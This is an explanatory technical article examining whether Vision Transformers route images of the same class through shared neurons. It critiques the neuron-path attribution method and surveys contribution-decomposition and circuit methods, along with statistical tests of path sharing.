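# Whether Vision Transformers Use the Same Neurons for Images of the Same Class

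## Neurons, layers and the idea of a shared path

A Vision Transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into small square patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes the words of a sentence. A ViT trained as a classifier scores each class on a fixed list, such as "zebra" or "revolver", and picks the one with the highest score. Much of the research on how these networks work uses ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Two ImageNet photographs of zebras may differ in almost every pixel if, for example, one shows a distant herd in dry grass and the other shows a single head in front of a fence. A good ViT labels both of them "zebra", and the question is whether it uses the same neurons to do so.

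The answer depends a good deal on what counts as a route, which is less obvious in a ViT than in many older network designs because of how its layers pass information on. It therefore helps to follow one image through the network.

### One image through ViT-B/16

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the ViT in three sizes. The smallest, ViT-Base, has 12 layers and 86 million parameters. The 16 in ViT-B/16 is the width of a patch in pixels.

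A photograph scaled to 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. A learned linear map turns the pixels of each patch into a vector of 768 numbers, and the network adds to it a second learned vector that encodes the patch's position in the image. The network also places an extra vector, called the class token, at the front of the sequence. Training sets the token's starting value, which is the same for every image. The network computes the class scores from the token's final value alone.

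The 197 vectors then pass through the 12 layers, each of which consists of two blocks. The attention block has 12 heads working in parallel, and it moves information between positions. Each head computes how strongly every position should draw on every other, and adds a correspondingly weighted mix to each. The feed-forward block works on each position separately, with the same weights everywhere. If z stands for the vectors that enter a layer, the layer computes

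z′ = z + Attention(LN(z))

z″ = z′ + FeedForward(LN(z′))

where LN is layer normalisation, a rescaling that keeps the vectors at a standard size. After layer 12, a single linear map turns the final class token into 1,000 scores, one per class.

In these equations, the "z +" at the start of each line matters most for the zebra question. Each block adds to the vector it receives rather than replacing it, so the vector at any position is a running sum of its starting value and everything earlier blocks have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) named this sum the residual stream and described it as a channel that all layers communicate through and that does no processing itself. The paper is about language models, but the ViT has the same additive structure.

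Class information builds up gradually in the stream. In *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023) applied the linear map that produces the final class scores to the vectors at every earlier stage, to see how highly the correct class already ranked. On average, its rank rose from block to block, both at the patch positions and at the class token. In ViT-B/32, a variant with larger patches, the correct class ranked first at 60.73% of patch positions by the last layer. That figure fell to 0.12% when they removed the attention between patches, so the patch positions depend on information from other patches to identify the class.

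They also found that patches outside the object were useful. When the object's patches were deleted from the input, the correct class still ranked first at 38.68% of the remaining background positions, down from 56.24%. Some of the evidence for a class therefore comes from its usual surroundings. The dry grass around the herd may provide such evidence while the fence behind the head may not, which is a reason to doubt that the model uses exactly the same components for both photographs.

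The class token seems to play a fairly small part until the late layers. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, kept it separate from the patches through the first 11 layers of ViT-B/16 and let it join them only in the twelfth. The network still classified 78.61% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, compared with 84.20% without the intervention. Most of the computation leading to the label can evidently happen at the patch positions, with the class token collecting the result near the end.

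### What counts as a neuron

The literature uses the word "neuron" in several ways; here it means one hidden unit of a feed-forward block. In ViT-B/16, the block's first linear layer expands each 768-number vector to 3,072 numbers, and a second linear layer reduces it back to 768. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the starting point for the question of shared paths. It treats each of the 3,072 outputs of the first linear layer as a neuron, which gives 36,864 neurons across 12 layers.

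Vilas and colleagues describe a useful way to picture what one such unit does, which they adapted from work on language models. Each neuron j has two vectors of 768 numbers, a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ. Leaving out constant terms, the block computes

hⱼ = kⱼ · x

FeedForward(x) = Σⱼ GELU(hⱼ) vⱼ

where x is the normalised vector at one position and GELU is a smooth function that passes large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones to nearly zero. The key tests for a pattern, and hⱼ is the strength of the match. If the match is strong, the block adds a large multiple of vⱼ to the residual stream. A neuron that helps towards "zebra" might have a key that matches stripes and a value that raises the zebra score, though the value may equally well be something that only a later block can use.

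The feed-forward block runs once at every position, so a neuron has one activation per patch, plus one for the class token. In ViT-B/16, that makes 197 activations per neuron and about 7.3 million per image (36,864 neurons × 197 positions). These activations can vary across an image, as with a layer 5 neuron that Ghiasi and colleagues found responds to gravel. In a photograph of a lizard on a pebbly road, it is active on almost all the rocky patches and inactive on those that contain the lizard. Calling a neuron "active for this image" therefore always requires a rule for reducing its 197 activations to one number.

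The choice of rule can matter. An average over patches would give a stripe neuron a low value for the distant herd, where few patches contain stripes, and a high value for the close-up, even if the neuron had the same function in both. Also, in the feed-forward block of layer 12, only a neuron's activation at the class token can affect the label, because no later attention step moves information from the patches to that token.

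Some neurons are probably tied to particular classes, mainly in the later layers. *ReMem* (2025), a study of how to fine-tune ViTs so that smaller networks can learn from them, found single neurons in the top feed-forward blocks that were highly predictive of the class label. It suggests that these blocks may behave like a collection of experts divided largely by class. For *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), people labelled 6,600 internal features of three ViTs. The labels range from colours and lines in the early layers to objects in the late ones. So if two zebra photographs activate the same neuron in layer 2, the most likely reason is that both contain a certain kind of edge.

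One neuron can also respond to several unrelated things. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in InceptionV1, an older image classifier, that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They call such neurons polysemantic. According to the residual replacement study, ViTs are more polysemantic than older convolutional networks such as InceptionV1. Two images may therefore activate the same neuron as part of different computations.

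### Why "path" can mislead

Wang and colleagues define a neuron path as a set of neurons, one from each layer, chosen to have the highest joint attribution score, a gradient-based measure of their combined influence on the output. A path in ViT-B/16 has 12 neurons. The name comes from the visual pathway in neuroscience, and the paper describes information as flowing along the path from input to output.

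What a neuron adds to the residual stream is available to every later block, and it stays there unless another block actively removes it. Elhage and colleagues describe "virtual weights" that directly connect any pair of layers, however far apart. It is therefore unsafe to read the path as a relay, in which a neuron in layer 3 activates one in layer 4, which activates one in layer 5. Ignoring normalisation, if neuron i in layer 3 adds a multiple of vᵢ to the stream, the match at neuron j in layer 9, at the same position, changes directly by that multiple of vᵢ · kⱼ. If this product is zero, i has no direct effect on j. The same holds if j is in layer 4, because neurons in adjacent layers have no special connection.

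Suppose a layer-3 neuron detects stripes on some patch and adds its value to the stream there. An attention head in layer 10 could copy that contribution to the class token, and the final linear map could turn it into a higher zebra score, without involving any neuron in layers 4 to 9. A path for this image would still include a neuron from each of those layers, because a path is defined as having one neuron per layer. The joint attribution score has no separate term for the effect of one chosen neuron on another, whether or not they are in neighbouring layers, so the 12 neurons in a path may form a chain or may contribute separately to the same answer.

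Researchers who want to make claims about connections usually speak of circuits instead. Olah and colleagues define a circuit as a set of features together with the weighted connections between them. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) adapt the idea to ViTs. They treat the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, and whose edges carry one node's output to a later node through the residual stream. A circuit is a subset of these edges, and it is faithful if restricting the model to them reduces its performance on the task by no more than some small ε.

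They object that work on neurons, including the neuron-path study, identifies important components without modelling the connections between them. This seems right, but their own graph treats all 3,072 neurons of a feed-forward block as a single node. An edge circuit can therefore show that the output of block 3 matters to block 9 for zebras, but not which neurons in either block are responsible.

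The residual replacement study compared choosing a circuit's internal features by their total influence with choosing them by their influence on features already chosen in the next layer up. The second method, which takes connections into account, raised the share of a supervised ViT's class score that the circuit could account for from 64.9% to 74.2%, averaged over circuits of different sizes. A more direct test of the connections measured how much the chosen later features weakened when the chosen earlier ones were removed, and the gain was small, from 46.9% to 48.6%. These features were extracted by a separate learned model and are not single neurons, so the figures do not carry over directly to neuron paths. They do suggest that the influential units and the connected units overlap a good deal but are not identical.

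### Three different claims about sharing

The claim that images of a class "use the same neurons" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The most literal reading, the *same-chain claim*, is that every zebra image has the same neuron path, with the same neuron chosen in layer 1, the same in layer 2, and so on up to layer 12. One zebra image with a different path would refute it.

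A *recurrence claim* is the statistical claim that, at some layers, certain neurons appear in the paths of many zebra images. It does not imply that many images share a complete path. Suppose that each of the 12 layers has a neuron that appears in 60% of zebra paths, and that the layers vary independently. All 12 neurons would then appear together in 0.6¹², or about 0.2%, of the images, so one should expect to find the complete chain in none of 50 zebra photographs. Real layers are presumably not independent, which would raise the figure, but a list of the most common neuron at each layer need not be the path of any actual image. A recurring neuron also need not be specific to zebras, as it may appear just as often in the paths of truck images.

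A *sufficiency claim* holds that some fixed part of the network, much smaller than the whole, is enough to classify zebra images correctly when the rest is switched off or replaced. This could be true even if the same-chain claim were false, since the fixed part might contain one route for the herd in the grass and another for the head at the fence. If the network has spare capacity, several different parts could each be sufficient. Neurons that recur in nearly every zebra path might still not be enough on their own, because they depend on others that never rank first in their layer.

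The main finding, from 2025, is that at most layers of ViT-B/16 certain neurons appear much more often than others in the neuron paths of a given class. Wang and colleagues found this by computing paths for the 50 ImageNet validation images in each of the 1,000 classes. They also found that classes with similar meanings tended to have similar patterns of neuron use.

Both results bear on the recurrence claim. The paper's introduction contains a stronger claim, that "common influential neuron paths exist" for images within the same category. This is closer to the same-chain claim than frequency counts for separate layers can support. Testing sufficiency requires a different kind of experiment, which keeps the favoured neurons and disables others, and the paper includes one.

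## How a neuron path is computed

To compute their recurrence counts, Wang and colleagues start with a list of 12 neurons per image, one for each layer of ViT-B/16. They produce this list with a scoring formula and a search. The formula extends a standard technique for measuring a single neuron's influence. Choices in both the formula and the search could make two zebra photographs look more or less alike than they are.

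### Integrated gradients for one neuron

Suppose we want to know how much one neuron contributes to the probability of "zebra" for a particular photograph. The gradient, which is the rate at which the probability changes with the neuron's activation, can miss this contribution because it only describes a very small change around the current value. Consider a toy network whose output is 2w until the activation w reaches 0.5, and stays at 1 from there on. At w = 1, the gradient is zero, even though setting w to zero would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

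Integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, avoids this problem by averaging the gradient over the whole range from zero to the actual activation. For a neuron with activation w̄, the attribution is

Attr(w) = w̄ × ∫₀¹ F′(αw̄) dα

where F(v) is the network's output for this image when the neuron has the value v, and α runs from 0 to 1. In the toy network the gradient is 2 over the first half of the range and 0 over the second. The average is 1, and so is the attribution.

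Wang and colleagues approximate the integral with a sum over 20 equally spaced values of α, from 0.05 to 1. In the toy network, nine of these values lie below the point where the output levels off and one lies exactly on it, so the sum gives 0.9 or 1.0, depending on how the software treats that point. Smoother functions should give smaller errors.

For a single neuron, the attribution integral equals F(w̄) − F(0) by the fundamental theorem of calculus. This is the drop in output when the neuron is set to zero and the change carries through the rest of the network. One extra run of the network with the neuron at zero would therefore give the exact answer, so gradients only save work if one backward pass (the computation that produces them) serves many neurons at once.

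The calculation starts from zero activation, so it measures a neuron's effect against a network in which that neuron is inactive. A neuron that is equally active for zebras and trucks therefore gets full credit for its effect. Starting from the neuron's average activation would credit only the effect of the difference between its activation on this image and that average.

Wang and colleagues first scored neurons individually and took the five with the largest attribution for each image. They compared ViT-B/16 with MAE-B/16, which has almost the same structure but first learned to reconstruct hidden parts of images. The distribution of influential neurons across layers in one model was almost the inverse of that in the other. They concluded that scoring neurons one at a time does not capture how information travels, since each layer should include at least one significant neuron for the information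 to flow through.

This step in the argument seems weak because the residual stream lets information bypass a layer, and the inverted distributions may only reflect two different kinds of training.

### The joint attribution score

To score several neurons together, Wang and colleagues take one neuron from each of the first N layers, with activations w̄₁ to w̄_N. They define F(w₁, …, w_N) as the probability of the image's label when these neurons have the stated values and everything else runs as usual. (The use of the label causes trouble for tests of sharing, as the next section explains.) All N neurons then rise together from zero to their original activations. The joint attribution score is

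JAS = (w̄₁ + … + w̄_N) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂w₁ + … + ∂F/∂w_N) dα

with each gradient taken at the point (αw̄₁, …, αw̄_N). The 20-step version replaces the integral with the average of the bracketed sum at α = 1/20, 2/20, …, 1.

Because F fixes the value of every chosen neuron, the gradient for a chosen neuron in layer 3 excludes any effect it has through the chosen neuron in layer 9. This is another reason not to interpret a path as a chain in which each neuron passes a signal to the next.

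With one neuron, the formula is ordinary integrated gradients. The usual extension to several neurons would multiply each activation by its own gradient and add up the results:

w̄₁ × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂w₁ dα + … + w̄_N × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂w_N dα

This sum equals F(w̄₁, …, w̄_N) − F(0, …, 0), the change in probability from silencing the whole set. The printed formula instead multiplies the sum of all activations by the integral of the sum of all gradients. For a path of 12 neurons, that gives 144 products, of which 12 multiply a neuron's activation by its own gradient. The other 132 are cross terms, which multiply one neuron's activation by another's gradient.

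A small example shows the effect that cross terms can have. Let the output be 2a + c, with a = 1, b = 5 and c = 1. The gradients are 2 for a, 0 for b and 1 for c. Suppose the search has already chosen a in layer 1, and b and c are the candidates in layer 2.

- The pair (a, b) scores (1 + 5) × (2 + 0) = 12, and its true contribution is 2.
- The pair (a, c) scores (1 + 1) × (2 + 1) = 6, and its true contribution is 3.

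The search would pick b, which has no effect on the output at all.

The general pattern is easy to see. Let A be the sum of the activations chosen so far and G the sum of their integrated gradients. If a new neuron has activation u and integrated gradient g, and adding it leaves G roughly unchanged, the score rises by about

ug + Ag + Gu

Only ug is the new neuron's own contribution. When G is positive, the term Gu raises a neuron's score for being active, whether or not the neuron affects the answer. The term Ag can raise the score of a neuron that is inactive but would affect the answer if it were active. In the example, b gains 10 from Gu alone, while c gains 4 from all three terms together.

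The ranking can also change with the units of measurement. If we record a on a scale ten times finer, then a = 10 and the output is 0.2a + c. The network and its output of 3 are unchanged, but the pair (a, b) now scores 15 × 0.2 = 3 and the pair (a, c) scores 11 × 1.2 = 13.2. Their true contributions are still 2 and 3. A sum of activations from 12 layers can have the same problem, because typical activation sizes may differ a good deal between layers.

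The published scores suggest that this is more than a misprint. A change in probability cannot exceed 1, apart from small errors in the numerical sum, but the mean score for ViT-L/32, a larger network with 24 layers, is 1.0086. Even an average change near 1 is implausible, because zeroing the same neurons lowered that network's accuracy by only about 5 percentage points. The calculation either included cross terms, used an output other than the probability in the definition, or combined the patches in a way that inflates the total.

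The score probably still finds neurons that matter, because zeroing them does more damage than zeroing neurons chosen by the rival criteria in the paper. This result is much weaker evidence that a particular neuron is the most influential one in its layer, and the recurrence counts depend on which neuron is chosen.

### One neuron, 197 activations

The formula uses one activation per neuron, but each neuron in ViT-B/16 has 197, so the formula also requires a rule for combining them. Wang and colleagues do not specify one, and different rules can give very different results.

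Suppose a neuron is active at only two patches. At the first, its activation is 1 and the gradient is 2. At the second, its activation is 5 and the gradient is 0. Multiplying at each patch and then adding gives 2, which is the neuron's true contribution if the output is linear. Summing the activations and gradients separately and then multiplying gives 6 × 2 = 12, and averaging each before multiplying gives 3 × 1 = 3. These last two results again include cross terms, this time from multiplying the activation at one patch by the gradient at the other.

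Another option is to use only the class token. This would be right for layer 12, but in earlier layers it would probably miss most of the computation, which can happen at the patch positions.

The rule for combining a neuron's activations across patches could affect whether the two zebra photographs have matching paths. A sum or average would score a stripe neuron higher in the close-up, while using only its highest activation would score it more evenly across the two photographs. Anyone reusing the scores should check which rule the released implementation uses and whether it pairs each activation with its own gradient.

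### The search and what it costs

With one neuron per layer, ViT-B/16 has 3,072¹² possible paths, or about 7 × 10⁴¹, so checking them all is out of the question. Wang and colleagues instead go through the layers in order:

1. In layer 1, compute the score of each of the 3,072 neurons alone and keep the highest.
2. In layer 2, compute the score of the chosen neuron together with each of the 3,072 candidates, and keep the candidate that gives the highest joint score.
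3. Continue in the same way to layer 12, without revising any earlier choice.

This search is greedy, meaning it takes the best available option at each step. It cuts the number of scores to 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 per image. Each score takes 20 forward and backward passes, for a total of 737,280. In general, the amount of computation grows as L·m·n·T·d², where L is the number of layers, m the number of steps, n the number of neurons per layer, T the number of positions and d the width of the residual stream.

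The running time reported in the paper is too short for this procedure. Wang and colleagues estimate 10 to 20 hours per experiment on NVIDIA A40 graphics processors, using the ImageNet validation set. For all 50,000 images, the steps above would take about 3.7 × 10¹⁰ passes, so finishing in that time would require between half a million and a million passes per second. One such processor can probably manage a thousand per second at best. The paper mentions computing the integrated gradients in parallel, which presumably means getting the gradients of many candidates from one backward pass. This is a sensible shortcut, but it gives a different score if all the candidates are increased from zero together, because each candidate's gradient then depends on the values of the others.

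The corrected score would take less computation to calculate exactly. It equals the change in probability when every neuron in the set is zeroed, so each candidate needs only one forward pass. Each image would need 36,864 forward passes and no gradients, which is still a lot for 50,000 images but much less than the printed procedure requires.

Even with a perfect score, a greedy search can miss the best path. Its main blind spot is redundancy. Let a and b be neurons in layer 1, let c and d be neurons in layer 2, and let all four have an activation of 1. Suppose the output is

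0.2a + 0.1d + min(1, b + c)

Silencing b alone changes nothing, because c keeps the last term at 1. Silencing a lowers the output by 0.2, so the search selects a. In layer 2, silencing c along with a still lowers the output by only 0.2, while silencing d along with a lowers it by 0.3, so the search selects d. The resulting path (a, d) accounts for 0.3 of the output, while (b, c) accounts for 1.0, but the search rejected b before it tested b and c together.

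The order of the search may also affect the path. The search starts with the layers that deal mostly with edges and colours, and the neurons chosen there are included in the score of every later candidate. If two neurons in layer 1 are nearly tied, a slight difference between two zebra photographs can decide which one is chosen, and the later choices may then differ too. The search records only the chosen neuron, not how close the scores were, so two images can have different paths even though the network processes them in almost the same way. This would make paths look less shared than the computation is. The cross terms could have the opposite effect if they favour neurons that are strongly active for nearly every image.

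### Largest activation and Influence Pattern

A path can be defined with any score, and Wang and colleagues compare theirs with two others. The simpler one picks the neuron with the largest activation in each layer. It needs only one forward pass and no gradients, but a neuron's activation is a poor guide to its influence. *From Heads to Neurons* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, gives several reasons: a highly active neuron may respond to several unrelated things, may make the answer less likely, or may add information that later attention steps filter out.

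The other rival is Influence Pattern, which Lu and colleagues introduced in 2021 for the language model BERT. Here the image itself changes, from all zeros to the actual photograph, and the score measures how strongly each chosen neuron moves the next:

I = ∫₀¹ (∂w¹/∂w⁰) × (∂w²/∂w¹) × … × (∂w^L/∂w^(L−1)) dα

Superscripts give the layer, and w⁰ is the input. Unlike the joint attribution score, this product treats the path as a chain, so it is zero if any link is zero throughout. That suits a claim that neurons relay information from layer to layer, but it is a strict requirement for a ViT, where neurons can also affect later layers directly through the residual stream.

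Wang and colleagues report these mean joint attribution scores for the paths that each criterion finds:

| Network | Largest activation | Influence Pattern | Joint attribution score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ViT-B/16 | −0.0034 | 0.0412 | 0.4078 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.0288 | 0.0841 | 0.6610 |
| ViT-L/32 | −0.0065 | 0.1227 | 1.0086 |
| MAE-B/16 | 0.0013 | 0.0030 | 0.0095 |

The method in the last column was bound to score well because its search maximises the quantity that the table measures. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and the removal experiments are the fairer comparison. Still, the near-zero scores for the most active neurons suggest that strong activation alone does not produce a high joint score, and that at least some neurons in a high-scoring path must have a substantial gradient.

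However, the scores do not seem comparable between networks. The mean score for MAE-B/16 is about a fortieth of ViT-B/16's, even though removing the chosen neurons harms MAE-B/16 far more.

### Contribution decomposition

Two later methods from a group at Stanford University also integrate gradients, but they ensure that the individual contributions add up to the total. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) introduces one of them, CODEC. It looks for groups of neurons within a single layer that tend to contribute together, rather than for one neuron per layer.

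The method first measures how much each neuron contributes to the output as the input changes from a baseline to the image in 10 small steps. At each step, it multiplies the change in the neuron's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation, then it adds up the products from all the steps. The output is the raw score of the class the network ranks first, so the method needs no label. If the network has no shortcuts around a layer, the contributions of all neurons in that layer sum to the total change in output, up to numerical error.

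Most of the work uses ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which applies each filter at every position of the image. The neurons that share a filter form a channel. Melander and colleagues compute a contribution at each position, then sum over positions to get one number per channel for each image. Summing last pairs each activation change with the gradient at the same position, which avoids cross terms between positions.

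They did this for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and found that contributions were sparser than activations in every layer they examined, so fewer channels mattered for an image than were active for it. Many contributions were negative, meaning that the channel was active but lowered the winning class's score. Ranking channels by activation cannot separate these from channels that support the class.

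The second step is to find recurring combinations of channels. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild its input from a few active components, compresses the table of contributions into "modes". Each mode is a weighted set of channels in one layer, and each image has a number for how strongly it uses each mode. The standard setting allowed three times as many modes as channels. On average across layers, the modes accounted for 85% of the variance in the contributions.

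The autoencoder was trained without class labels, yet some of its modes correlated strongly with particular classes. These modes correlated better with class membership than single channels did, and better than modes built from activations, especially at intermediate layers. This suggests that images of a class may share a combination of units rather than a single unit in each layer. If so, a path with one neuron per layer would capture only part of what they share.

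The evidence for ViTs is more limited. Melander and colleagues applied the method to ViT-B by treating sequence positions like image positions and summing over them. Contributions were again sparser than activations, and the modes were more useful than activation-based ones for making targeted changes to the network. But switching off the selected units worked less well than in convolutional networks, and Melander and colleagues consider how best to combine the positions an open problem. Each mode also covers only one layer, so the method does not show how a group in layer 3 connects to one in layer 9.

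### Complete Path Contribution

*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) extends the same calculation to whole paths. Each path runs from one input pixel through one neuron in each layer to the output. Its contribution is the product of the gradients along it, multiplied by the change in the pixel and accumulated as the image changes from the baseline to the photograph. The formula is mathematically equivalent to a 2020 measure by Lu and colleagues, a forerunner of Influence Pattern.

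Liu and colleagues add a proof that the contributions are complete at every level. The contributions of all paths sum to the change in output, and those of the paths through a given neuron sum to that neuron's contribution. Summing the neuron contributions over the positions of a convolutional channel gives the channel contribution in CODEC. For the output 2a + c from the earlier example, with a, b and c as inputs, the method correctly gives 2 for a, 0 for b and 1 for c.

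The advantage over scoring neurons is clearest when effects cancel. One of their toy networks computes a + b − ab, where a hidden unit supplies the product ab. Set a = 1 and b = 2, with zero as the baseline, so that the output is 1. The four paths then contribute as follows:

- a directly to the output: +1
- a through the product: −1
- b directly to the output: +2
- b through the product: −1

The total is 1, as it should be. Neuron a has two strong effects that sum to zero, so a method that scores whole neurons would rate it as unimportant. Removing one path at a time is also misleading, because removing either of the two paths through the product eliminates the whole product. Each of these paths then appears to contribute −2, and the four effects sum to −1 instead of 1.

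Liu and colleagues found the same kind of cancellation in a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits. One neuron in its first hidden layer was active for images of the digit 3 but contributed almost nothing to the score for "3", because the routes by which it raised and lowered that score nearly cancelled out. They also point to language models, where switching off one attention head often makes others compensate. In both cases, a component can be heavily involved in producing an answer and still get an importance score near zero.

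Unlike the greedy search, their search never permanently discards an option. For each partial path, it computes an upper limit on the contribution of any full path that begins that way. It always extends the partial path with the highest limit, even if that means returning to an earlier alternative. Once a complete path has the highest limit, no unexplored path can contribute more. In a 12-layer network with 128 neurons per layer, the search found the 100,000 strongest of about 1.5 × 10²⁸ paths in 11 minutes on a laptop.

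Liu and colleagues tested layer-by-layer selection in a three-layer digit network using a beam search, which keeps many candidates at each layer where a greedy search keeps one. When the search selected by the importance of individual neurons, it had to list about 10,000 times as many paths as they had asked for before it included all the strongest ones. This figure does not apply directly to the joint attribution score, which rates sets of neurons, because their paths are chains. But it is a reason to doubt that a search keeping one candidate per layer finds the best path in a ViT.

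One path may represent very little of a network's computation. In the digit network, fewer than 0.1% of the paths were enough to account for half of the output, which Liu and colleagues rightly describe as sparse. But the network has about 1.6 billion paths, so that share could still include more than a million. If ViTs are similar, the strongest path for a zebra photograph is a very small sample of the paths involved, and two photographs could have different strongest paths while sharing most of the others.

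No one has yet run this search over the neurons of a ViT. Storing the gradients between every pair of neurons takes too much memory for large transformers. For the language model GPT-2 small, Liu and colleagues put the requirement at 2.5 terabytes for one pair of layers. In ViT-B/16 they instead examined paths through attention heads in two chosen blocks, using an average ImageNet image as the baseline. They needed many more steps than the 20 in the neuron-path study. For the class "pill bottle", the sum of the parts differed from the total by 1.8% with 128 steps and by 0.2% with 512. This suggests checking whether 20 steps are enough for neuron paths, though it does not prove they are too few, because the two methods integrate along different lines.

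For blocks 1 and 10, nearly all of the output came from paths that bypassed the heads of both blocks through the residual stream. Paths through a head in each block generally made a small net contribution, with positive and negative effects of similar size. Across the 50 pill-bottle images, the main patterns in these contributions varied in strength and sometimes in sign. So the same heads can affect the classification of two images of the same class differently.

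Liu and colleagues compared four classes (pill bottle, mailbag, tape player and convertible) in blocks 1 and 5. The pairs of heads with the largest average contributions were mostly the same in all four. Four classes are too few to generalise from, and heads are much coarser units than neurons, but the result is an example of components that recur within a class without being specific to it.

Other recent work on vision models scores the connections between neurons. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) builds circuits by testing whether one neuron in a pair depends on the other and whether the two respond to related content. It produces several circuits for one image, each for a different visual concept. For a zebra photograph, it could in principle find separate circuits for stripes and grass, which a single path with one neuron per layer has to combine.

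## How to test whether a path is shared

Once every image has a path, comparing two zebra photographs means comparing two lists of 12 neurons. The paths may overlap because ViT-B/16 uses particular neurons for zebras. They may also overlap because a few neurons rank first for nearly every photograph, because the score refers to the label "zebra" both times, or because both photographs contain dry grass. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of overlap, so a test with the right comparisons can distinguish them.

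### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure counts the layers in which two images have the same neuron. If n_l(x) is the neuron in layer l of the path for image x, then

A(x, y) = number of layers l in which n_l(x) = n_l(y)

which runs from 0 to 12. The 50 ImageNet validation images of a class form 1,225 pairs, and the average of A over those pairs is the within-class agreement, W. The between-class agreement, B, is the average over pairs that take one image from each of two classes. W measures consistency, and W − B measures class specificity.

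Pairs of paths match less often than frequency counts might suggest. If 30 of the 50 zebra paths contain the same layer 7 neuron and the other 20 each contain a different one, two zebra images match in that layer with probability (30 × 29)/(50 × 49), or about 36%.

An average can also hide subgroups. Suppose 25 photographs of distant herds all share one path, and 25 close-ups all share another that has no neurons in common with the first. W is then 5.9. W would be about the same if every layer had two popular neurons and each image's path included one of them at random. But in the first case every pair shares either 12 neurons or none, while in the second about 96% of pairs share between 3 and 9. A plot of A for all pairs is therefore worth including alongside the mean. Subgroups of this kind occur in language models. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that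 different sentence templates for the same task activate distinct circuits, and recommends a separate search for each template.

Mutual information measures how much the neuron in a given layer reveals about the class:

I(C; N) = Σ P(c, n) log₂ [P(c, n) / (P(c) P(n))]

The sum runs over all classes c and neurons n. The result is zero if the neuron is independent of the class, and at most log₂ 1,000, or 9.97 bits, for 1,000 equally common classes. If half the classes were animals whose images always used neuron a, and the other half were objects whose images always used neuron b, the result would be 1 bit. W would be perfect in that layer, even though zebras and horses would use the same neuron.

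With only 50 images per class, the usual estimate of mutual information is biased strongly upward. If a search picked one of the 3,072 neurons at random for each of the 50,000 validation images, the true mutual information would be zero. But the 50 images in a class can cover at most 50 neurons, so each class would appear to have its own small set, and the estimate from the observed frequencies would be about 5.9 bits. The bias is worse for complete paths. If no two images shared a path, the estimate would still be the maximum of 9.97 bits.

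Predicting the class of new images avoids this bias. One can record how often each neuron appears in each layer for 40 images per class, then assign each of the remaining 10 to the class whose frequencies make its path most probable. Neurons that never appeared among the 40 need a small nonzero probability. Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. With 10,000 held-out images, the standard error at that level is 0.03 percentage points, so even an accuracy of 0.2% would be clearly above chance, though too low to be of much interest.

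Paths can predict class well even when images of the same class share few neurons. If zebra paths were spread evenly over ten neurons in each layer, and no other class used those neurons, prediction would be almost perfect, but two zebra images would share only 1.2 neurons on average. So a full test needs to measure both how well paths predict class and how many neurons images of the same class share.

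### Why beating chance is not enough

If a search picked one of 3,072 neurons uniformly at random in each of 12 layers, two images would share 12/3,072, or about 0.004, neurons on average. Almost any real method will exceed this figure, even if the neurons it finds are not class-specific. Suppose that in each layer one neuron ranks first for 60% of images, whatever their class. Two images then share 12 × 0.36 = 4.3 neurons on average, over 1,000 times the random figure. But this average is the same for images of the same class (W) and images of different classes (B), so the neurons are not class-specific.

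Cosine similarity, which Wang and colleagues use to compare the neuron frequencies of two classes, is misleading in the same example. If the remaining 40% of images in each class have neurons that appear only once, any two classes have a cosine similarity of about 0.98. Subtracting each neuron's overall frequency first would remove most of this effect. Comparing two halves of the same class would also help, because it gives the highest similarity one could expect between different classes.

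Circuits made of edges have a chance baseline of their own. The usual measure here is Jaccard similarity, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. If each circuit holds a random fraction p of the network's edges, an edge belongs to both with probability p² and to at least one with probability 2p − p². The expected similarity is therefore close to

p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

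The chance value is 0.053 for p = 0.1 and 0.33 for p = 0.5. The ViT-B circuits of Żukowska and colleagues keep fewer than 10% of edges with near-perfect accuracy on their own class, so their chance value is below 0.053.

This baseline is also too weak on its own. If each circuit holds 10% of the edges, and half of those belong to a core that every class needs, two unrelated classes have a similarity of about 0.36, nearly seven times chance. Circuit size also limits similarity. A circuit with 5% of the edges can have a similarity of at most 0.5 with one with 10%, even if the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one.

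Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, ran into both problems with GPT-2 small, a language model that the study represented as a graph with 32,491 edges. Mahale searched for the circuit behind a single task under thousands of combinations of defensible settings. The mean similarity between the resulting circuits was 0.14, about 45 times chance for circuits of the median size. Mahale wrote that beating chance at this scale "is not evidence of much", and the median pair of circuits shared only 4% of its edges.

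Mahale also wrote a short statement of each circuit's size and location, counted how often pairs of statements conflicted, and did the same for random circuits of matching sizes. Statements about the discovered circuits conflicted more often than those about random circuits when all sizes were pooled (73% of pairs against 68%), but less often among circuits of equal size (27% against 42%). Circuit comparisons should therefore hold size fixed, or at least report results separately for each size.

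### Favourite neurons and complete paths

In their plots of neuron frequency, Wang and colleagues draw a dotted line joining the most frequent neuron in each layer. Perhaps only a few images follow the whole line, so it does not necessarily show a path that the class shares.

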